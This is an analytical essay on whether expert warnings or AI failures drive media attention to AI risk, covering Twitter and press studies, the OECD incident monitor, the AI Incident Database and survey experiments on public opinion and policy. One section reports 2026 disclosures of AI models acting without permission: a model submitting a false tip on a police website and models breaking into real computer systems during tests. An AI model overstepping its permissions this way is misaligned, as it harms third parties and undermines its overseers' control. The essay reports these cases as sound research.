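From their study of Twitter, Neri and Cozman concluded that experts who took public positions on AI, and not disasters, had driven the perception of AI risk. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention to AI as a danger to humanity rose sharply in late 2014.
2. No AI disaster came before the rise.
3. Warnings by prominent people did come before it.
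4. Therefore the warnings caused the rise.

There is good evidence of the late 2014 rise on Twitter and some evidence of it in the American press. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles with terms such as "killer robots" and "existential risk" reached their highest share of AI coverage in 2015, the year after Musk's and Hawking's warnings. The open letter against autonomous weapons, also published in 2015, may account for part of that peak.

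No AI disaster came before the rise in attention, but one that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to write about it. Attention to existential risk must therefore come from arguments, or from smaller events that people read as signs of something worse. Kasperson and colleagues described the second possibility when they wrote that a minor reactor accident can alarm people more than a deadly train crash. Experts will always appear more influential than existential disasters, so it is more informative to compare their warnings with lesser failures, such as a faulty trading program or a fatal car crash.

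### Two trading failures

The flash crash of May 2010 wiped nearly $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes, according to the London School of Economics. In August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in less than an hour when old code unexpectedly became active.

Automated systems were central to both failures, and both did real damage, but few people at the time seem to have connected them with AI. Regulators first blamed the flash crash on a "fat finger", a human typing error, according to Business Insider's *What actually caused 2010 "Flash Crash"* (2016). CNN's headline on Knight Capital was about "bizarre trades". Scholars who study such failures usually write about algorithms rather than AI. Nobody seems to have counted how many news reports from 2010 and 2012 mentioned AI, so these examples only suggest how the press presented the failures.

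People connected these events with AI later. In 2016, Business Insider warned that such mishaps could do more damage as society came to depend on "artificial" intelligence (its quotation marks). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, now includes the flash crash and that article. The Future of Life Institute, which published the January 2015 open letter on AI research, retells the story of Knight Capital in an article on AI's threat to the financial system. An event can only make people worry about AI if they think AI was involved, so the database entry does not show that an AI disaster drove the rise in concern, which came more than four years after the flash crash.

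Reporters in 2012 had good reason not to call Knight Capital's failure an AI accident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Knight's old code, which sent orders according to fixed instructions, hardly meets that definition.

The two failures show that large losses caused by software were not enough to make people fear AI, but people might have reacted differently to an equally large loss that everyone blamed on AI.

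### Why 2014 and not earlier?

Prominent warnings were not enough on their own either. Bill Joy called AI a threat to human survival in a magazine article in 2000. The New York Times put the Asilomar meeting on its front page in 2009, and British tabloids wrote about the "Terminator studies" centre in Cambridge in 2012. Neri and Cozman's study covers the period of the last two, yet fear of extinction became popular on Twitter only at the end of 2014. If warnings caused the change, the 2014 warnings must have been more effective for some reason.

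Hawking and Musk may have drawn more attention than the scientists at Asilomar partly because they were far better known and their warnings fitted into a headline or a tweet. People may also have been readier to believe them because AI had visibly improved. Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri.

Progress in deep learning is the most serious rival explanation, because it could have caused both the warnings and the public's interest, even if warnings like Hawking's had no effect. But progress was gradual, so it does not explain a change within a few months very well. It also does not explain why Twitter users who thought about AI's risks thought mainly of extinction. A person impressed by a self-driving car might more naturally worry about accidents or taxi drivers' jobs.

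Films are a weak explanation for a similar reason. *Transcendence* gave Hawking and his co-authors an occasion to write, and the *Terminator* films supplied images and vocabulary. But fear of extinction did not become common on Twitter when *Terminator Salvation*, in which machines hunt the last humans, came out in 2009. Films probably helped people imagine the dangers once they had heard the warnings.

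Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a different kind of rival explanation because the book is itself an expert's warning. If it caused the rise, Neri and Cozman were right about the role of experts, but the cause was a long argument rather than Hawking's and Musk's short remarks. The effects of the book and the remarks are hard to separate because Musk recommended the book in the same tweet in which he compared AI with nuclear weapons. Twitter's growth is easier to rule out because its user numbers barely changed between the third and fourth quarters of 2014.

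The most plausible account combines two of these causes, progress in AI and the warnings about it. On this account, progress gave the speakers a reason to warn and made their audience more willing to believe them, while the warnings determined when attention rose and why it focused on extinction. The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published daily figures that show attention rising just after a particular warning.

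### Tay and the Uber crash

Two failures widely associated with AI came after the warnings. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona.

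Chuan and colleagues found that American coverage of AI grew in both 2016 and 2018 and dealt more often with ethics in 2018. But Tay's release and the Uber crash each came soon after other major news. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol eight days before Tay's release, in a match that newspapers around the world reported. The Uber crash happened one day after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Yearly or monthly figures cannot separate the effects of events that close together, so researchers would have to read the articles to see which event each was about.

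In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) provide some evidence of what the articles covered. As students at George Washington University, they used software to group the reports in the AI Incident Database by similarity. They concluded that reporting on AI incidents began "in earnest around 2015". Reports from 2015 and 2016 were sparse and dealt mainly with racism and sexism in search algorithms. Robots and self-driving cars were also prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. After 2018, reports about self-driving cars kept growing rapidly, while those about robots declined. By 2019, attention had moved towards systems that affect many people, such as software that police use to predict crime.

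This could have happened because the Uber crash made journalists more alert to self-driving cars, or because companies put more of these cars on the road and they were in more accidents. The starting date is also uncertain, because the database opened to the public only in 2020 and its contributors had to go back and find the earlier reports.

Neither failure seems to have made the press more interested in extinction. The share of articles about killer robots and existential risk peaked in 2015, before either failure happened. A car that fails to stop for a pedestrian makes people think about car safety, and they won't see it as a sign that AI will escape human control unless someone makes that connection for them. Accidents therefore appear to have influenced coverage of the particular harm they involved, and warnings appear to have influenced coverage of existential risk. Neri and Cozman's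 conclusion fits existential risk much better than it fits AI risks in general.

### How the OECD turns news into incidents

Researchers now have far more data on AI failures than they had for 2014. The OECD runs a public website that tracks AI incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm.

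The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software builds the monitor's list from news articles. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's software keeps the groups tagged with concepts such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day. A small language model reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.

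The models next classify each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles by different outlets, giving priority to those ranked highest in their country. Finally, the software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already on the list, and a model checks whether any of them describes the same event.

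About ten of the 1,000 daily events remain after this process, although the OECD also gives an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day. The higher figure cannot be right for the whole period since the OECD adopted this method in November 2024, because it would have produced about 23,000 entries by early December 2026. The entire list had only about 19,660 then.

Two features of the OECD's method make trends harder to study. Before November 2024 the OECD used older machine-learning software, and it has been reprocessing the earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, differences between entries from before and after that date may be partly due to the change in software. The software also adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for months can be listed several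 times.

Media coverage of harmful AI incidents has grown, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Most of the extra AI news must therefore have come from something other than incidents, such as new products, investments and politics.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) divides the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media (pictures, sound and video made by AI), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage rose for some themes, fell for some and was intermittent for others. A few striking cases would tend to produce intermittent coverage, while a harm that spreads along with the technology would tend to cause a steady rise. But the OECD measured each theme relative to the others, so a theme can lose share even if journalists write more about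 it each year.

### Why these counts cannot settle the question

Incidents would not necessarily be causing coverage if the monthly number of incidents on the OECD's list rose together with the monthly number of articles about AI's dangers, because software finds those incidents in news coverage. If newspapers hired more technology reporters, the reporters would discover more failures and write more articles, and both numbers would rise even if AI systems were failing no more often. Incidents that no journalist reported would not be counted in either.

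Warnings make the problem worse, because they can enter the list as hazards. Of the 20 latest entries on the list in early December 2026, all dated 4 or 5 December, eight were incidents and twelve were hazards. Three of the hazards were just warnings by prominent people. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, had spoken of catastrophic risks at a conference. Bill Gates had urged the US Congress to regulate AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, had said that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years. A researcher who measured "real events" by the combined total of incidents and hazards would therefore count such warnings both as warnings and as events.

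Another six of the twelve hazards concerned the fear that AI could break encryption, which the US National Security Agency had just warned about. Two of these entries recorded the same fall in Bitcoin's price, to below $50,000, as investors worried about its security. Nobody had broken Bitcoin's encryption. The losses followed the warnings, although the word "hazard" suggests the opposite order. Kasperson and colleagues would have called the fall in price a secondary effect.

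Counting only incidents would exclude most of the warnings, but the count would still depend on news coverage. This is also true of the AI Incident Database, although people play a larger part in building it. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors combine those about the same event into one entry. Booth (2026) reported in the Time article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the whole of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the increase partly reflected greater media scrutiny. The 2022 starting point also exaggerates the growth. Chen and colleagues noted that the database took in fewer reports that year because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents.

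The overall rise also varied greatly between harms. Booth reports that malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation campaigns, had increased eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and of misinformation generated by AI fell in 2025. Media scrutiny is therefore unlikely to explain everything, since greater scrutiny alone would probably have raised most categories together. Deepfake videos did become cheaper and more convincing. But journalists' interests can also shift from one harm to another, so the differences between categories are only suggestive evidence of changes in the harms themselves.

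Editors' choices affect the count too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes 109 entries added between February and April 2026. He had been searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed, and several of the new entries were 2024 medical scams that used deepfakes of Croatian or Bulgarian public figures. Only eight of the first 26 entries in the batch describe events from February 2026 or later. Researchers should sort entries by the date of the event, not the date they were added, and expect the figures for past years to keep changing.

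The database can also generate news. Atherton notes that the Guardian took up his previous analysis, on deepfake fraud, in February 2026. That analysis had identified a trend in entries that were themselves based on news reports. The database can influence academic studies too. Allaham and colleagues drew some of their search words for collecting articles about AI risks from 2,724 reports in the AI Incident Database. This probably helped them find relevant articles, but the kinds of incident already in the database also influenced what they found.

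### The same events, different risks

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues suggest that outlets are quite selective about which events they cover. If events alone determined coverage, outlets in the same country would emphasise much the same dangers, since they have the same events to report.

Allaham and colleagues studied six countries and calculated what share of each country's articles on AI's negative effects mentioned each of seven categories of harm. The table shows three of these categories.

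| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Some of these differences may reflect local events. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid in South Africa and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination and toxic content received more attention there. Comparing countries therefore cannot show whether editors or events caused the differences.

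In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harm and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets' articles. The two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that were supposedly biased against conservatives, and about Google's Gemini producing pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a facial recognition system had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

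Deliberate misuse was similarly split, appearing in 43.1% of right-leaning articles and 36.2% of left-leaning ones, with each side worrying that AI would help spread the other's propaganda. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-leaning articles and 36.7% of left-leaning ones. Outlets only slightly to the right of centre had the highest share, 40.2%, so the differences do not follow a steady trend from left to right.

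Many of these stories were about real events, such as the pictures Google's program produced and the police's arrest of Woodruff. But an outlet's politics helped determine which events it presented as examples of "AI risk". Researchers therefore can't predict coverage well by counting failures unless they also know who was harmed and which outlets found the case useful.

In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues measured existential risk separately and found it in 9.0% of articles on AI's harms in both Europe and the Middle East, a higher share than in any other region. It was least common in Africa. No region has experienced an existential catastrophe, so local disasters cannot explain the difference. It must come from the people journalists quote, the debates they follow or their editors' priorities.

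For other harms, events and warnings are harder to separate. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. A story about jobs may report that a company has replaced its translators with AI, or that an economist expects companies to do so. The economic category includes both kinds of story, so its size doesn't indicate which is more common.

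### When companies report their own incidents

In 2026 AI companies began to disclose actions their models had taken without permission. These disclosures are hard to classify as either events or warnings, because each one reveals an event and also gives the company's expert view of what it means.

In one case, an incident reached the news only after the company involved disclosed it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only on 7 October,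 when Anthropic told them. Anthropic published its report two days later, and news coverage followed immediately.

The event received no coverage for 83 days. It did no visible harm, and nobody outside Anthropic knew that an AI was responsible. The disclosure made it news, but a general warning that AI models might misuse government websites would probably have received much less attention than a false tip about a real murder. The coverage seems to have required both the event and the disclosure.

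Companies also influence how journalists describe the events. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour in its report was a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The word makes the problem sound like too much of a good quality. The Philadelphia police described the same event differently, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Fortune printed both descriptions but put the police's words in the headline.

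More serious cases had come to light over the summer. On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI had recently made a similar disclosure.

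Anthropic found three such cases by scanning about 141,000 test records, but the scan missed a batch. In August, staff came across the missing records while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to SecurityWeek, a computer security news site, these records contained a fourth case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. The number of known incidents thus depends partly on how carefully a company searches its records, and a company that searched less carefully would appear safer.

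These delays can reverse the apparent order of events and coverage. The OECD's list includes the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September. The models had broken into the three organisations' systems between April and July, and Axios had reported it on 30 July. A researcher who used the entry's date as the incident's date would wrongly conclude that the press coverage came a month before the incident.

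The same break-ins returned to the news as a regulatory matter in mid-October, in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the European Commission was considering formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The OECD's software listed the planned investigations as a new incident, dated 4 December. The break-ins therefore contributed to at least two entries, although the models had not broken into anything new.

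No real failure preceded Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014, but the models had escaped their test environments, and both companies had said so, before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. The incidents may have helped his warning spread by giving readers a concrete example of a model that its makers had failed to contain. Mrinank Sharma's post in February, before the disclosures, reached far fewer people, but the two cases differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that the incidents made Coxon's warning spread.

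### What data on timing would separate the explanations

Researchers would need three dates for each event: when it happened, when somebody recognised AI's part in it, and when the public learned of it. These dates nearly coincide for the Uber crash but are weeks apart for the false murder tip. The public knew of the flash crash years before people began to describe it as an AI incident. Researchers would also need the share of each day's articles that cover AI risk, with separate figures for extinction and for harms such as accidents or fraud.

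With such data, the main explanations make different predictions.

| If the main cause is | Attention should rise | The articles should mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Within a day or two of a statement, even when no incident has occurred | Quote the speaker and repeat the wording |
| Incidents | When the public learns of a failure, even if nobody famous comments | Describe the failure and the people affected |
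| Progress in AI | Gradually, starting before the warnings | Discuss new products and abilities |

Researchers should take the dates of events from records that do not depend on journalists. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law now require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, although Booth notes that only the most serious ones qualify. Police and court records could supply the dates of others. Researchers could also use these records to find out how many comparable failures never reached the news, which they cannot learn from a list compiled from news reports.

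Warnings are harder to study than events because people often issue them in response to something. If a scientist speaks out the day after an accident, either the accident or the warning could explain a rise in coverage. The most useful warnings to study are those whose timing was almost random. Hawking's remark to the BBC on 2 December 2014 comes close, since it arose from a question about his speech software and not from any failure or breakthrough. If tweets and articles about extinction were steady in late November and jumped on 2 and 3 December, Hawking very probably caused the jump. He was probably adding to an existing rise if they had already been climbing at the same rate for weeks. Researchers with access to archived tweets and articles from those weeks could check this now.

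## Does coverage change public opinion and politics?

Media coverage could influence how society deals with AI by making people aware of it, making them more worried about it, or changing what governments do. These effects can occur separately. Someone who learns about ChatGPT from a newspaper may think it harmless, and a government may ignore a danger that worries most of its voters. The evidence that coverage raises awareness is fairly good. Experiments show that it can also raise worry, at least briefly, but there is little evidence that this happens in everyday life, and even less that coverage changes laws.

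### News and tweets as substitutes for surveys

Fast and Horvitz presented thirty years of New York Times articles as evidence of "public perception", although their only check outside the newspaper was on Reddit. Schiff (2024) also used Times articles as a stand-in for public opinion in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, a study of the US Congress. Newspaper archives are convenient for this because researchers can't go back and survey people about AI in 1995.

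Editors' choice of stories has little to do with what readers believe. Ryan Heath, who used to work at Axios, told Freethink he was not surprised "that the negative scenario gets more clicks". People click on alarming stories they don't believe, so an editor who follows the clicks may print more alarm than readers feel. Company press releases push coverage in the other direction. Researchers cannot simply correct for these two effects, because they don't know which is larger in a given year.

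People who post on social media are not a representative sample of the public. In *Tweeting AI*, ordinary users who posted about AI in 2017 were more positive than the experts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, which uses 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In those surveys, 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 11% of American adults. The studies are seven years apart and define experts differently, but people who use the hashtag #ai are probably much keener on AI than most Americans.

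Schiff's data also allow a comparison of the two substitutes. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 Times articles from 2017 to 2019. The two did not rise and fall together, as they should have if both reflected the public mood. In weeks when the Times published one standard deviation more articles on AI than usual, the number of tweets was 0.1% lower, which is indistinguishable from no change. Words connected with ethics appeared in about 5% of the tweets and at least two-thirds of the articles. Part of that gap exists because articles are longer and so have far more chances to contain such a word.

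Kouloukoui and colleagues compared surveys with posts on X. In the surveys, 87% of people were concerned about privacy, 87% about cyberattacks and 82% about job losses, while 12% had confidence in the government's handling of cybersecurity. People also expressed worry in the posts, especially about ethics and algorithms, but only the surveys could show how many people held a view.

Surveys can also mislead, because someone who never thinks about cyberattacks may still tell an interviewer they are concerned. A subject can be rare in social media posts even when nearly everyone in a survey says it worries them, since posts contain only what some people bring up unprompted, while surveys record how a broader group answers when asked.

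### Coverage makes people aware

The most direct evidence on awareness comes from the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined whether the news was starting a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly hostile public debate about a supposed threat. They surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly in 2023 and compared the answers with 2,056 articles on ChatGPT from 17 outlets, counting a newspaper and its website separately.

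Dubèl and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to articles on ChatGPT in the four weeks before each survey. They multiplied the number of days a week the person used an outlet by the number of these articles it had published, then added up the totals for all outlets. For example, if a newspaper published 20 such articles and a website published 10, someone who reads the newspaper every day and visits the website twice a week scores 7 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 160. They then took the logarithm of the score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results.

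The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. Those with higher exposure tended to hear of it sooner. Among people who had not heard of it at the previous survey, the statistical model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above the average) would have heard of it by the next one, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). The model controlled for age, education, television news and social media use, among other things.

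Many people who saw little news coverage also heard of ChatGPT, so coverage seems to have sped up a growth in awareness that was happening anyway. The survey itself may have contributed, because respondents learned from it that ChatGPT existed.

Agenda-setting theory is about whether news coverage makes people think an issue is important, which is different from knowing about it. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites a Swedish study by Shehata and Strömbäck in which issues with more news coverage came to seem more important to the public. They found no such effect for issues that got little coverage. Their study was not about AI, but it suggests that the sparse coverage of the early 2010s did less to make AI seem important than the much heavier coverage after ChatGPT.

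### Does coverage make people more worried?

Dubèl and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), how ChatGPT would affect society. Exposure to positive or negative articles had no detectable effect on their answers. The average was 3.58 in the first of these surveys and 3.59 in the last. It dipped to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but had recovered by the summer. Dubèl and colleagues did not test whether the letter caused the dip.

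The exposure score is rough because it relies on people's usual reading habits rather than a record of the articles they read. The tone of the news was also fairly steady, so readers had few changes to respond to. But the same kind of score did predict awareness, so an equally large effect on opinion would probably have shown up too.

Public opinion of AI changed in some countries after ChatGPT's release. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that Swiss people became less willing to accept decisions by AI between 2022 and 2023, and more likely to want human control. It suggests that news about chatbots' errors and biases contributed, but does not test this. In the United States, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from about 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and was 51% in 2024, according to McClain and colleagues.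 Coverage grew a lot in those years, but millions of people also began using chatbots and finding their faults themselves.

An experiment can separate these causes because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three experiments to test the common criticism that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI causes now. Price cites one example of this criticism, an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and address the risks AI poses today. If the criticism is right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation.

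Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

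Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the main ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
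|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If 28 of every 100 readers moved up by one point and the rest did not change, the average would rise by 0.28. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

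Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the criticism, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small, insignificant rise. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about extinction therefore made people more worried about extinction without reliably making them less worried about other harms.

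The experiments measured the effect of five headlines on people who had already lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage. They do not show how long the added worry lasted or what effect months of such headlines would have. People can also rate themselves very concerned about every risk at once, but institutions have to divide limited time among risks. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings a year and uses three for extinction, it has three fewer for discrimination, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effects on funding and regulation.

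Messages about AI's effects on jobs, relationships or mental health may raise public concern more than warnings of extinction do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, after testing messages on 1,063 people. They wrote in November 2025 that communication about existential risk had not mobilised the public for long. Jacob Coxon's warning ten months later attracted wide attention, but it is too early to say whether that will last.

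A study that averages across all readers can also miss effects that go in opposite directions, such as when an article makes liberals more worried and conservatives less worried by the same amount. *In AI We Trust* (2025), based on a national survey of American adults, found that the link between people's media habits and their trust in those who manage AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives.

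In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine how exposure to AI in news and in entertainment relates to people's estimates of AI's development. They draw on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to the media gradually shapes people's picture of the world. Any relationship could run in either direction, since people who expect human-level AI soon may seek out more news and films about it.

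### The public is more worried than the experts

Pew's surveys in the summer and autumn of 2024 found that AI experts were less worried about AI than the public, even though some experts have warned about its risks.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
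| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

The two groups agreed about bias and nearly agreed about inaccurate information. Both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among specific concerns, they differed most over jobs, which were not the subject of the 2023 warning about extinction.

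One possible explanation is that the press gives a lot of space to a worried minority of experts, so the public hears more alarm than most experts feel. But people also have their own reasons to worry about their jobs, and AI experts may feel safer in theirs. A single pair of surveys cannot show how much each explanation matters, but it does show that heavy coverage of experts' warnings had not brought the public's views into line with those of experts as a group.

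Experts also disagree about whether to trust companies with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Experts do not agree on the main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by 23.5% for concentration of power and 22.1% for disinformation. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

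### Does coverage change what politicians do?

Schiff tested whether tweets and news coverage predict how much attention politicians pay to AI. For each week from 2017 to 2019, he counted the public's tweets about AI, Times articles about it and tweets about it by members of Congress, who posted 1,477 in total. He also used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics and international competition. The table shows how much one group's output changed in weeks when another's was one standard deviation higher than usual. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

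| Influence of | On | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | Congress | +22%* | +20%* | +13% |
| Times articles | Congress | +13%* | +18%* | +14% |
| Congress | Times articles | +8%* | +9%* | +6% |
| Congress | Public tweets | +2%* | +2%* | +3% |

The effects on Congress are small in absolute terms. Its members together posted six to seven tweets about AI in an average week, so a 22% increase is about one and a half extra tweets. The figures also compare events within the same week, so they cannot show which came first. Schiff used a second model, which uses the previous two weeks to predict each group's output. The public's tweets still predicted those of Congress, but the influence of the Times was now borderline.

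Schiff concluded that the public influences how much attention Congress pays to AI in general and to innovation, but found no such influence on its attention to AI ethics. The study could easily have missed one, because Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject. The estimated effect of Times coverage was also as large for ethics as for AI in general, so the results are weak evidence that ethics differs.

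Schiff also warned against treating these links as proof of cause and effect, because an outside event, such as a new AI strategy in China, could prompt everyone to tweet in the same week. The "public" here means people who use the hashtag #AI, and some of them may be lobbyists or company employees trying to reach politicians.

The share of tweets about AI by members of Congress that dealt with ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the share among the public rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Most of the politicians' interest must therefore have come from somewhere other than the public. It may have come from the press, since the Times was also writing more about ethics, or from researchers, campaign groups or the politicians' own staff.

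*Setting the AI Agenda* concludes that academics, rather than politicians, are leading the Swedish debate, meaning that they write more of the opinion articles. It did not test whether politicians responded to those articles, and it used no parliamentary speeches, bills or votes. The researchers searched the opinion pages in a newspaper archive covering January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles, 74 of which they judged to be mainly about AI. Three of the researchers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, divided up the articles and coded the risks each one emphasised.

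Politicians wrote 12 to 14 of the 74 articles, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Nine of these did not make risk part of their argument, and three dealt with short-term risks. The total number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, mainly because of articles on short-term risks. But a minister might respond to an alarming article by ordering an inquiry instead of writing an article, and the study would not record that. The study notes that much of the regulation that applies in Sweden comes from the European Union, so Swedish politicians may have had less reason to lead a national debate.

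Politicians' own documents from before ChatGPT provide similar evidence. According to AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence*, Malmborg's doctoral thesis examined political documents and debates in the EU, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. It found that politicians of all parties wanted more AI and almost none asked critical questions. If Nordic newspapers mentioned AI's risks as often as Austrian and American ones did in the late 2010s, their coverage did little to make politicians more critical. Malmborg added that more critical voices had emerged since then.

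The warnings of 2023 reached governments. Price notes that the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament all discussed existential risk before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. But ministers could have heard the warnings without news coverage, because the heads of leading AI companies, some of whom signed the statement on extinction, met officials in person. Galanos traced mentions of famous commentators in policy documents, but these do not establish whether the warnings reached governments through the news.

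Kasperson and colleagues expected growing public concern about a risk to have secondary effects, including new regulation. To show that coverage caused a particular law, researchers would need to know what politicians were planning before the coverage began and what else influenced them. Parliamentary records can help with the timing. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, analysed debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Comparing such debates with daily news counts could show whether politicians took up a danger before or after the press did. Researchers would still have to read bills and interview the people who drafted them to learn whether the coverage changed what went into the law.
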